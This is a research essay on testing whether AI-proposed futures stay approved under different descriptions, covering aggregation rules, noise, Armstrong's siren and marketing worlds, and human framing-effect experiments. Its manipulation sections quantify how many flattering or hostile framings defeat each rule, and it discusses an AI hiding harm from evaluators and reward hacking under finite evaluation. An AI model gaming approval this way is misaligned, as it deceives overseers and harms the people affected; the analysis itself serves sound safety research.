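If Q contains only equal weights, this formula gives the mean. If Q contains every possible weighting, an opponent can put all the weight on the worst framing, which gives the minimum. If no framing can receive more than half of the weight, the opponent can do no better than to put half on each of the two worst, which gives the mean of the worst 20% when there are ten framings.

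The soft minimum allows every weighting but adds a penalty for departing from equal weights. As Li and colleagues show for losses, it equals the lowest possible value of the weighted mean plus the penalty, (1/β) Σ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ). For future A with β = 5, the lowest value comes from putting 86% of the weight on the bad framing. The weighted mean is then 0.21 and the penalty 0.32, which add up to the 0.53 in the table. A larger β reduces the penalty for concentrating weight on the worst framing.

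*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the worst-case rule to rankings based on agreement. Given a set of probabilities, we can rank x above y only if x does at least as well under each of them, or we can rank x and y by their minimum across the set. The second method ranks pairs that the first leaves unranked. In the example, agreement leaves all three futures unranked because the order of each pair changes with the framing. Ranking by the minimum puts B first, then C, then A.

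Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow for hedging, which causes a problem for the invariance test. Suppose future x scores 0.9 when the framing stresses security and 0.3 when it stresses independence, and future y scores the reverse. Both fail at a threshold of 0.6. If an evaluator scores a coin toss between them by averaging, the toss gets 0.6 under both framings and passes. The AI would then be approved to bring about one of two futures that each failed. Designers can avoid this by applying the test only to single futures.

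### Duplicates

Adding nine more copies of A's bad framing cuts A's mean from 0.82 to 0.48, even though the copies add no information. Adding nine more copies of a good framing raises it.

| Rule | A's ten framings | Plus nine copies of the bad framing | Plus nine copies of a good framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Quantile at 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
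| Soft minimum, β = 5 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Hurwicz's rule, h = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column is more worrying if an AI writes its own descriptions. Under the soft minimum, nine paraphrases of a flattering account would lift A above the 0.6 threshold, even though A's damning framing still scores 0.1.

Only the minimum and Hurwicz's rule are unaffected, and a theorem by Hurwicz, which he later refined with Kenneth Arrow, explains why. If a rule ignores duplicate framings and the order of framings, ranks futures consistently, and never ranks a future below another when it scores at least as high under every framing, then its ranking can depend only on each future's lowest and highest scores. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof.

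With two framings, the scores (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) must be equally good, because only the order differs. Duplicating the first framing gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), which must also be equally good. A future that scores 0.1, 0.9 and anything in between is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so it must be exactly as good as both, whatever its middle score.

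The drawback of ignoring middle scores is that Hurwicz's rule and the minimum rank two futures equally when both range from 0.3 to 0.9, even if the other eight framings each give one future 0.4 and the other 0.85. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) addresses this by giving every rank its own weight, from the lowest score to the highest. All the rules in the table except the soft minimum are special cases. If every weight is above zero, raising a middle score always raises the overall score, but duplicate framings then affect the result again.

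Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that a rule that ignores duplicate states cannot always rank an option higher when it is better in one state and at least as good in the rest. The proof assumes that the order of states makes no difference, that rankings are transitive, and that adding a third option does not change how two others compare. Leximin, which breaks ties in the minimum by comparing the second-lowest scores and then the third-lowest, always ranks such an option higher but is sensitive to duplicates. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to duplicates is no special objection to averaging, since every plausible rule has it. The result matters more for ranking futures than for the invariance test. A future passes that test if its lowest score reaches the threshold, so ties do no harm.

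Counting framings properly would help, but there is no obvious way to do it. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, do not assume a fixed list of states, and there is no fixed list of descriptions of a future either. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct if some possible option would turn out differently in them, but expects this to produce an enormous number of states. The same rule would produce an enormous number of framings, since almost any change of wording could alter the score of some future.

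Another repair is to make similar framings share their weight. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study systems that learn a scoring function from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They show that near-copies of an answer, such as one with an adjective replaced by a synonym, can distort the result, and they give less weight to answers that resemble others. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object that this scheme can give very different weights to nearly identical answers. Their method gives near-copies nearly equal weights, and adding a copy changes only the weights of items close to it. They designed it for test suites in which several tasks measure the same skill, a problem closer to that of redundant framings.

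With ideal weights, the ten copies of A's bad framing would share the original's weight of one-tenth, and the mean would stay at 0.82. But Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of similarity measure to users. A measure based on meaning could merge rewordings that change the verdict, just as a filter for near-duplicates could.

### Noise

An evaluator's scores vary a little even when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a future deserves the same score under every framing and each reading adds an independent, normally distributed error. The mean is right on average, but the minimum picks out the unluckiest reading. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected size of the most extreme of n such errors, in standard deviations:

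(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

On average, the lowest score is about 1.5 standard deviations too low with 10 framings, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a future that should score 0.70 has an expected minimum of 0.62 over 10 framings and 0.57 over 100. With a threshold of 0.6, it would usually pass with 10 framings and fail with 100. Minimum scores can therefore be compared across futures only if the futures have similar numbers of framings.

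Errors in the scores affect the other rules less. By the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), the second-lowest of ten scores is on average about 1.0 standard deviation too low. If designers keep the share at 20% and use 100 framings, they use the 20th-lowest score, which is about 0.9 too low, so adding framings doesn't make the problem worse. On average, the soft minimum is too low by at most β/2 times the variance of the errors, however many framings there are. With β = 5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, that is less than 0.01.

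Rules that use only the worst few scores also rely on little data. *Tail based portfolios* points out that the worst 1% of 200 observations is only two observations, which is not enough to show what the worst cases are like. Likewise, the worst 5% of 40 framings is only two framings.

Designers who want to keep the minimum can reduce the noise first by having four fresh readers score each framing and averaging their scores, which halves the standard deviation. The future that deserves 0.70 then has an expected minimum of 0.64 over 100 framings, which is above the threshold, but the test needs 400 readings.

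### Manipulation

Someone who can add descriptions may want to block a good future or win approval for a bad one. Suppose a good future scores 0.8 under each of ten framings and a bad one scores 0.4 under each of ten. A hostile describer can write admissible framings that score 0.1, and a friendly one can write framings that score 0.9. The table shows how many framings each would need to add to change the result at a threshold of 0.6.

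| Rule | Hostile framings needed to block the good future | Friendly framings needed to pass the bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | No number is enough |
| Hurwicz's rule, h = 0.25 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 1 | 71 |
| Soft minimum, β = 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Quantile at 20% | 3 | 41 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 |

A single hostile describer can control the minimum, and a large group of friendly ones can control the mean. The soft minimum is a poor compromise here, since one hostile framing still blocks the good future and 23 friendly ones can pass the bad one. The quantile resists both kinds of manipulation better, but it does not protect people whose objection appears in fewer than a fifth of the framings.

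An AI can write a flattering paraphrase with almost no effort, so needing 71 of them is hardly more of an obstacle than needing 7. Designers would have to limit how many descriptions each party can submit. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses a related property called false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part several times under different accounts. The minimum has this property against friendly describers, because extra praise never raises it. A hostile describer needs only one description, so a limit on submissions won't stop them, and the rules on admissible framings have to do so instead.

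In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that people who rate AI outputs can gain by misreporting their preferences, both when a method maximises average welfare and when it maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater. For the averaging method, they prove that one dishonest rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. Scoring each framing from 0 to 1 limits such exaggeration, since an eleventh framing can then move the mean of ten others by at most about 0.09.

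Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie can leave average welfare at 1/k of the best possible level, where k is the number of raters. Under extra assumptions, a method based on the median nearly removes the incentive and still approaches the best outcome as the numbers of raters and answers grow. A median is hard to manipulate because someone already above it cannot raise it by exaggerating. But it would be a poor choice for the invariance test, because a fault that only a minority of descriptions reveal would never affect the result. The median score of future A, for example, is 0.9.

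### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on why some scores are lower than others. If every framing conveys the same facts and the scores differ only through independent errors, the mean is the natural estimate of the score the future deserves, and the minimum is too pessimistic. If the lowest score comes from the only framing that mentions a serious fault, averaging in the approval of the other nine readers makes little sense, because they did not know about the fault. The minimum is then the better rule, especially when the decision is irreversible and designers have checked the framings and reduced the noise. The minimum also requires only that the scores be in the right order, while the mean and the soft minimum depend on the exact sizes of the gaps between them. The mean treats a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 as equal to a drop from 0.2 to 0.1, and the soft minimum gives the second drop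 more weight.

Designers could combine the worst-case and average rules by grouping framings that state the same facts. They would average the scores within each group and then take the lowest group average. Averaging reduces the effect of loaded words and careless readers. Copies of a framing would join its group instead of counting as new evidence. This would no longer be the invariance test, because a future could pass even if people refused it under one admissible wording of the facts.

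A quantile is easiest to justify when the rate of defective framings is known. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring the worst 10% of losses can be more reasonable than concentrating on the single worst. If an audit found that one framing in ten was unfair or misread, designers would have a reason to discard some of the lowest scores, but they still wouldn't know how many. With ten framings and independent defects, two or more are defective 26% of the time, so discarding one score would often be too few. None is defective 35% of the time, and the discarded score would then be a valid objection. Rockafellar and Uryasev prefer the mean of the worst share to the quantile, partly because the quantile is harder to optimise and can have many misleading local optima. The mean of the worst share also responds to how bad the lowest scores are, so an AI cannot gain by concentrating all of a future's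 harm in the framings that a quantile ignores. The size of the share depends on how much weight a single framing could deserve, and 20% is right if none could deserve more than five times an equal share.

Hurwicz's rule suits designers who cannot control duplicates but find the minimum too strict. With h = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, a future with a perfect score under its best description needs at least 0.47 under its worst. The drawback is that one flattering description can supply the perfect score.

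The soft minimum suits cases where low scores are partly error and partly information. Designers could set β by asking what score, if given under every framing, would be as acceptable as future A's nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1. An answer of 0.7 implies a β of about 2.5, 0.6 implies 4.0, and 0.5 implies 5.5. Alternatively, they could decide that any score below v must block approval. A β of ln(n)/(t − v), where t is the approval threshold, guarantees this because the soft minimum is never more than ln(n)/β above the lowest score. With t = 0.6 and v = 0.2, β would be 5.8 for 10 framings and 11.5 for 100. β has to rise with the number of framings because otherwise enough favourable scores could outweigh one below v.

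Both methods express a moral judgement as a number. Designers should make that judgement before they see the candidate futures, because someone who already knew the scores of A, B and C could make any of them win by setting β to 2, 5 or 8.

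## Thought experiments: futures that are hard to criticise

The rules for combining scores all take the candidate futures as given, but an AI searching for a high-scoring future also decides which futures people judge. Armstrong described the danger of searching widely in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), using a thought experiment about an evil AI.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

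Suppose people have confined a superintelligent AI without realising that it is evil. It designs future worlds and people inspect them. If they approve of one, the AI brings it about exactly as shown. The AI cannot lie about a design, so it can do harm only through its choice of designs.

People inspect a world with what Armstrong calls inspection criteria: their values, the ways they look around, the summary measures they rely on and any clever checks they devise. These criteria are far simpler than a whole universe, so the AI can design a world that meets all of them and fill the rest with suffering. Armstrong imagines a siren world that looks strange and frightening at first. As the inspector explores, the world seems to confirm half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, and every doubt is resolved. The suffering remains at a level of complexity beyond any human mind.

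The argument works without the evil AI. If an AI could design such a world, that world is one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them would come across it.

Good worlds may still outnumber siren worlds, since being happy is easier than being miserable while keeping up a show of happiness. But the search picks whichever world does best on inspection, and Armstrong expects this to be a marketing world, one built to impress inspectors. A marketing world need not hide anything terrible, but it may lack most of what makes life good. Armstrong compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel whatever rates best on the inspector's scale. Happy people seldom make a point of showing their happiness to possible observers.

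One reader objected that the things people value are too closely connected for a world to have much of one and little of another. Wealth, education and equality tend to rise together, and a fast, efficient car has to be aerodynamic even if the buyer doesn't ask for that. Armstrong replied that many worlds may have plenty of two valued things, but the world with the most of one may still have little of the other. For example, the world with the fewest abortions might be one where nobody conceives.

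*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where an AI maximises a score that covers only some of the attributes people care about. It proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. In the paper's example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero, so the total is 20. An AI that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

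The proof assumes that giving up some of a missing attribute always frees resources for the others. Making a car brick-shaped frees no resources, so the reader's objection works for aerodynamics. It works less well for freedom because, as Armstrong points out, an AI with more control over people's behaviour can make their world look better.

Even a score that covers everything and is almost always right can rank a terrible world first. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An AI values the other three settings exactly as people do but gives the collision the highest value. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a test on randomly chosen ones would almost certainly miss a single such error. They prove that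 such errors can exist, but leave open how likely training is to produce them. The problem also applies to the worst-case rule, because a future's lowest score over all framings is still a single number. That number could be right for nearly every future and wrong for the one it ranks first.

### Searching less

Armstrong proposes searching less hard. Suppose one random world in a million is acceptable, one in a trillion is a siren world, and a siren world looks better on inspection than any acceptable one.

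| Method | Chance of choosing a siren world |
|---|---|
| Take the best of 5 trillion worlds | 99% |
| Take the best of 5 million worlds | 1 in 200,000 |
| Take the first world that passes inspection | 1 in a million |

Five million worlds are enough to include an acceptable one 99% of the time. Armstrong originally suggested taking the best of a limited number, and credits a reader with the idea of taking the first that passes. Armstrong also suggests considering only the 33 million or so worlds that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions. These are more likely than random worlds to include something good because people chose those decisions for their importance.

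Cross and colleagues favour a similar idea, the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. To reach the acceptable worlds in this example, it would have to draw from the top millionth, and its chance of picking a siren world would then be about one in a million.

All these methods rely on siren worlds being rare among the candidates, which some readers doubted. One pointed out that a botched attempt at a friendly AI might produce a world that looks like a siren or marketing world, and that botched attempts are more likely than successful ones. If nine such worlds pass inspection for every good one, the first to pass is bad 90% of the time. Another reader imagined that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in a small company that later builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI would exist only if people chose its world, so it would have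 a reason to make its world pass. Armstrong had allowed for this by assuming that no AI in the candidate worlds is trying to pass inspection, but that may be hard to verify.

A similar dispute followed *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post arguing that an AI searching every plan for the highest grade will find plans that fool the grader. A commenter replied that people consider very few ideas and still fall for cults and dangerous ideologies, so harmful ideas must be fairly common. The author accepted that they may be more common than the post assumed, but added that other people had shaped many of them to win converts. Similarly, siren worlds may be very rare among random worlds but common among worlds that an AI has designed to win approval.

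The invariance test is compatible with Armstrong's remedy if the AI proposes the first future that passes, but maximin is not, because it requires searching for the future with the highest worst-case score.

### What the worst-case rule changes

If people see only one description of each future, the search favours the future with the most persuasive description. Under the worst-case rule, one very persuasive description does not help. Armstrong's inspector falls for the siren world over hours of exploration, which a fresh reader given a page of figures never experiences. The rule should therefore be fairly good at rejecting marketing worlds whose appeal depends on presentation. It is less effective when the persuasion is part of the world itself. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined the paperclip AI covering the Earth with billboards that argue for building it, so that an accurate picture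 of any street would include the argument.

Hidden harm is harder to deal with. It lowers the worst-case score only if some description can convey it, the rules admit that description, somebody finds the description, and the description changes the evaluator's judgement. A search for high worst-case scores will therefore tend to favour futures whose harms fail at least one of these conditions, even if nobody intends it to.

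A future can be hard to criticise when its harm is spread over many people. Suppose a building material shortens each of 10 billion lives by a day. That adds up to 27 million years of life, over 300 times the loss if the material instead killed 1,000 newborns who would otherwise have lived to 80. The newborns' parents could write a devastating account, but nobody can tell that they have lost a day. A rule that an account's emphasis must match the size of the harm might even exclude an account that dwells on the lost day, since a day is about 1/29,000 of an 80-year life.

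If farmland loses 0.1% of its fertility each year, it loses about 8% over an 80-year life and 63% over a thousand years. Every inhabitant could truthfully describe nearly normal harvests, so the larger loss would be missed unless somebody thought to describe the whole thousand years.

An evaluator may easily find and describe a statistical harm but not be moved by it, since people tend to respond more to one identified victim than to a large number of victims. Armstrong's example of a terrible world is one where large numbers of simulated people are tortured. These people may have no way to tell anyone outside. One commenter thought suffering might be impossible to detect if a superintelligence deliberately disguised it.

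In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove under a few assumptions that an AI trained on a limited evaluation puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out. The problem grows with the number of tools the AI uses, because each interacting pair of tools adds another thing that could go wrong. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of these with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. The institutions of a future also interact, so by analogy a fixed number of descriptions per institution probably covers less of a more complicated future.

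### A toy model

Let b be a future's benefit, h its harm, and e the share of the harm that the most damning admissible description conveys. Then:

worst-case score = b − e·h

true value = b − h

The scores here are in the same arbitrary units as the benefit, not on a scale from 0 to 1. A description that exaggerates the harm has an e above 1.

| | b | h | e | Worst-case score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
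| World 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| World 2 | 9 | 20 | 0.1 | 7 | −11 |
| World 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Maximin picks World 2, which is by far the worst, and puts World 3 last although it is the best. World 2 beats World 1 whenever World 2's e is below 0.25. If people saw only a flattering description that left out all the harm, World 2 would lead World 1 by 9 to 5, so maximin narrows the lead from 4 to 3.

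The model also shows why a search would add hidden harm. Suppose each extra unit of harm brings 0.3 units of benefit, as when a factory saves money by polluting. Each extra unit then changes the worst-case score by 0.3 − e and the true value by −0.7, so the search adds harm wherever e is below 0.3 and removes it wherever e is higher. If people described one kind of pollution better, the search would shift towards kinds they still describe badly.

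A future passes a threshold of t if its harm is at most (b − t)/e. The next table shows how harmful a passing future can be when b is 9 and t is 3.

| Lowest possible e | Most harm that can pass | Worst true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12 | −3 |
| 0.1 | 60 | −51 |
| 0.01 | 600 | −591 |

Raising the threshold to 6 helps only a little. With e at 0.1, a future worth −21 could still pass. The test's protection therefore depends mostly on how low e can go. The model uses a fixed e, which may be too optimistic. If people react only slightly more to a million deaths than to a thousand, e falls as the harm grows.

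### Can a future be bad beyond description?

In 2019, Armstrong returned to the subject in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* In the toy model, this question is whether e can be near zero for a terrible world. One argument suggests that it can, because people can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and far fewer without their values changing. A powerful AI could presumably build a world whose faults none of those descriptions would reveal, and there is no reason to expect that only good worlds could have faults hidden in this way.

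A world can be too complex to describe in full and still have a fault that fits in a sentence, just as "there is broken glass in the sand" is a useful warning even though nobody can describe every grain on the beach. This argument from complexity therefore works only if the fault itself is too complex to describe, and nobody can give an example of such a fault without describing it. When a commenter imagined a world whose only sufferers cannot speak, Armstrong replied that the commenter had just described it.

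The commenter then compared such worlds to bad art, which people can recognise without being able to say what is wrong with it. The comparison is reassuring for the invariance test, because people who see a bad painting still dislike it. A film or diary of such a world might similarly convey a fault that nobody can put into an argument.

Armstrong also argues that a trustworthy AI, one that always speaks in a way that increases people's understanding, could always summarise a terrible world. At a minimum, it could report that the world is an indescribable hellworld. People's values are vague and changeable, so some procedure has to work out what they are, and the AI could probably name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced that value. Since values come from people, Armstrong finds it hard to see how a world could violate them in a way that nobody could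 summarise.

People can create something without being able to follow all its consequences. They invented the rules of chess, yet some endings take more than 500 perfect moves to win, and no grandmaster could explain why each move is necessary. A computer can still summarise such a position as a win for White, and people believe it because they trust the computer.

The invariance test cannot rely on that trust, because a hostile describer can write "this is an indescribable hellworld" about any future, even an excellent one. If readers believe the sentence, every future fails the test, but if they ignore it, a real hellworld keeps its high score. Armstrong doubts that anyone will build an AI trustworthy enough to settle the matter, and thinks that anyone who did would probably have already solved the problem of making AI friendly.

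A summary might also appeal to a value that the reader does not hold yet. Suppose a Roman senator is considering a future with slavery in every country, and a trustworthy AI reports that the senator would condemn slavery after years of reflection. The senator might believe this and approve of the future anyway. Taking the senator through those years of reflection might persuade him, but it could also change what he values. In the comments on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. Another commenter expected the lecture to change mainly people's views about means, not their ultimate values. Armstrong replied that people often have no ultimate values on a subject until somebody raises it, and that the values they then form often depend on how it is phrased. So the rules might exclude the only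 description that conveys the fault, because it changes the reader's values.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) gives the name "No Indescribable Hellworlds" to the hypothesis that somebody could always explain to people why a bad option is bad. The post considers it neither clearly true nor clearly false, and notes that a weaker version might protect people only from sufficiently bad options. The toy model can represent this weaker version by requiring e to be at least 0.5 for any harm above 20 and allowing it to be lower for smaller harms. World 2 then still passes a threshold of 3, but no future with a benefit of 9 and a true value below −11 can pass.

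The post also warns that an AI trained to argue against options could learn to turn people against almost anything. World 3 fails this way because a description makes its harm seem three times as large as it is.

### Can a future be good beyond description?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2022 that no future is indescribably good. If a future is good, Steiner expects the reasons to make sense to people, perhaps only after long thought or with the help of tools whose reasoning they can follow. A future that still seems bad after all that effort is probably bad. Steiner thinks ethics develops out of human lives, unlike the laws of physics, which don't depend on us and so can be too complicated for any human to understand.

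The chess example is a problem for this argument too, since people may be unable to follow what their own values imply. It is also unclear which people the reasons must make sense to. One critic imagined two populations who differ in a single gene and, however long they reflect, disagree about whether the characters people imagine have moral worth. One population would alter human minds to stop them creating such characters. The other would find this repugnant, and each would be appalled by the other's ideal world.

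Even if Steiner is right, a good future can easily fail the invariance test. One damning description is enough to reject it, even if a good explanation exists, because the test also counts readers who never saw the explanation. Suppose people in some future share their memories freely and have lost interest in privacy. A reader who learns how this came about and what people gained from it might approve. A reader who learns only that "nobody has a private thought" might refuse, and the future would fail. Designers could attach the explanation to every description, but they would have to do the same for a siren world, whose explanation might be just as convincing.

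## Experiments with people: how often framing changes the verdict

The number of futures the invariance test rejects depends partly on how easily people's verdicts change when a future is described differently. Psychologists have measured such framing effects for more than 40 years, but mostly with short hypothetical choices, so their results apply to whole futures only by analogy.

### The disease problem

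In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, with 600 lives at stake. The gamble had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students who read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of another 155 who read that 400 people would die under it, only 22% did.

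The effect has held up well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) compares estimates of its size using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A 1998 analysis of over 100 framing studies found a d of 0.31, and a 2018 update that corrected for unpublished results found 0.52. The Many Labs project, which counted every participating laboratory's result, found 0.60 for the disease problem. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about the same on a similar measure. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 28 percentage points between the two groups.

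Another team systematically varied the problem, replacing human lives with money, animals or crops and changing the amounts and probabilities. The average gap was about 26 points. *Online panels in social science research* found that people who had seen the problem before were just as susceptible. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, about 100 people chose between a sure option and a gamble, and the wording made a clear difference only when the chance of winning was high. In that case, 79% gambled under the loss wording and 29% under the gain wording.

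Some other kinds of framing matter much less. Kühberger reports that messages stressing the benefits of an action and messages stressing the harms of inaction differ in persuasiveness by only about d = 0.10. For food, positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. A framing can therefore raise an approval score a lot while barely changing what people intend to do.

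### What a gap between groups can show

In the original experiment, 72% of people accepted the certain programme when it was described by lives saved, and 22% accepted it when it was described by deaths. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody knows how they would have answered the other. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50% of people (72% minus 22%) would have changed their answer with the wording. The share could be as high as 94% (72% plus 22%) if nobody would have accepted the certain programme under both wordings.

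If a share p of people chooses an option under one wording and q under the other, the share whose choice depends on the wording is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The table gives these bounds for several versions of the disease problem, including one that LeBoeuf and Shafir gave to 234 Princeton students (*Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, 2003).

| Source | Certain option, "saved" | Certain option, "die" | Share whose choice depends on wording |
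|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50% to 94% |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | 72% | 32% | 40% to 96% |
| *Online panels in social science research*, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33% to 85% |
| Over 40 studies combined, in Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22% to 96% |

The highest figures seem unlikely, because many people would have to react in the opposite direction from usual. But a gap of 22 points does not show that 78% of people have stable views.

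### Giving one person both wordings

Experiments that give each person both wordings match the invariance test more closely. In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. The students also voted twice between two political candidates whose policies stayed the same while the status quo changed. On the disease problem, 28% changed their choice, and 38% changed their vote.

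These rates probably understate how much the wording matters, because people carry their first answer over to the second version. When students first answered the disease problem, 25% chose the gamble if the wording was about lives saved and 57% if it was about deaths, a gap of 32 points. Over both answers, about 21% of students switched in the direction the wording predicts and 7% in the opposite direction, a net gap of 14 points. This net gap is the average of the gaps among first and second answers, so the gap among second answers must have been about −4 points. It would have been 32 if everyone had ignored their first answer, and −32 if everyone had repeated it.

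A reader who has approved of a future under a flattering description may approve of it again under a hostile one, partly to stay consistent. This carry-over makes the order of descriptions matter, and is another reason to use fresh readers for each description.

Thinking harder helps people stay consistent more than it protects them from the influence of the first wording they see. LeBoeuf and Shafir used a questionnaire to measure how much students enjoyed demanding thought. Among high scorers, 79% made the same choice under both wordings of the disease problem, compared with 65% of low scorers, but the first wording influenced both groups equally. In a separate experiment with 365 students and seven problems, asking for reasons did not reduce the effect of framing either.

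People resolve more of their inconsistencies when they see both versions of a case together than when they reconsider each one separately. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Their ratings differed in 62% of pairs, but this counts even one-point differences, so the share of pairs in which the verdict flipped would be lower. Participants fully resolved 38% of the inconsistencies when they reconsidered the cases one at a time, and 52% when they saw both cases on one screen. Asking them to check their earlier answers for consistency brought no clear further improvement, and some people recognised an inconsistency but left it in place.

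Having somebody else do the checking may help. In two experiments with British adults, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people notice inconsistency more readily in others than in themselves (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). But a reader can restore consistency by dropping a sound objection as well as by withdrawing a mistaken approval, so consistency alone is not the aim. The same is true when people see competing arguments together.

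### Moral judgements and the case of philosophers

Approving a future is partly a moral judgement. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise in philosophy makes such judgements less sensitive to order and framing. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants judged dilemmas about a runaway boxcar in varying orders, then a version of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown. Half were told to reflect and to consider "different ways of describing the case", and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

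The philosophers were no less susceptible to wording and order than the other participants. Neither reflection, familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced the effects. If experts cannot correct for a framing by imagining alternatives, telling evaluators to imagine other descriptions is a poor substitute for showing those descriptions to them.

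The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from such findings that moral intuitions are unreliable, and that people need independent confirmation to be justified in holding them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how often framing determines the judgement. In one experiment she cites, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When participants read about a stranger buying the car before they read about a friend buying it, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference to mean that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order.

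Demaree-Cotton estimates that, across 30 statistically significant effects, an average of about 80% of judgements stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified, and the 20% of judgements that changed is well below that. She says she has no strong intuition about where the limit lies, but thinks the burden is on Sinnott-Armstrong to show that 80% is too low.

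Her calculation assumes that a framing never moves people in opposite directions. Without that assumption, the order could have determined up to 46% of the judgements about the car, just above Sinnott-Armstrong's figure. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) raise a similar objection to relying only on comparisons between groups. They gave the same people both versions of four types of moral framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable, which is a narrower claim than that moral intuitions in general are unreliable.

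Even figures from people who judged both framings need a baseline, because people also change their verdicts when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and to judge them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On three of the dilemmas, 10%, 16% and 20% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other. If 25% of verdicts reverse when people see a new framing a week later, much of that may be ordinary instability.

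### Values that form during the question

People may sometimes have no view before they are asked, in which case a change of answer is not the sign of error that both sides of this dispute take it to be. In 1980, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein called values "labile" when people have not worked out what they want, so that the way a question is asked helps create the answer. They suggested approaching such questions from several perspectives. Conflicting answers can reveal that a person has no settled view, and considering the perspectives can help the person form one.

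A future fails the invariance test if a person's verdict on it changes with the description, even if the person could reach a settled view with more time. But whoever guides the person towards a settled view also gains influence over what that view is.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by the same three psychologists in which a small difference in description affected people's judgments. A hypothetical vaccine reduced the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains. Few people have a prior opinion about how much it matters whether a vaccine fails at random or against one strain.

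According to query theory, framings shape answers by changing which reasons people recall first as they decide. *A meta-analysis of query theory* combined 27 papers and found that framing changes this order (d = 0.34), and that the order and content of people's thoughts account for part of framing's effect on choices. A hostile description could therefore lower a score by bringing objections to mind before benefits, even if it gave the reader no new information.

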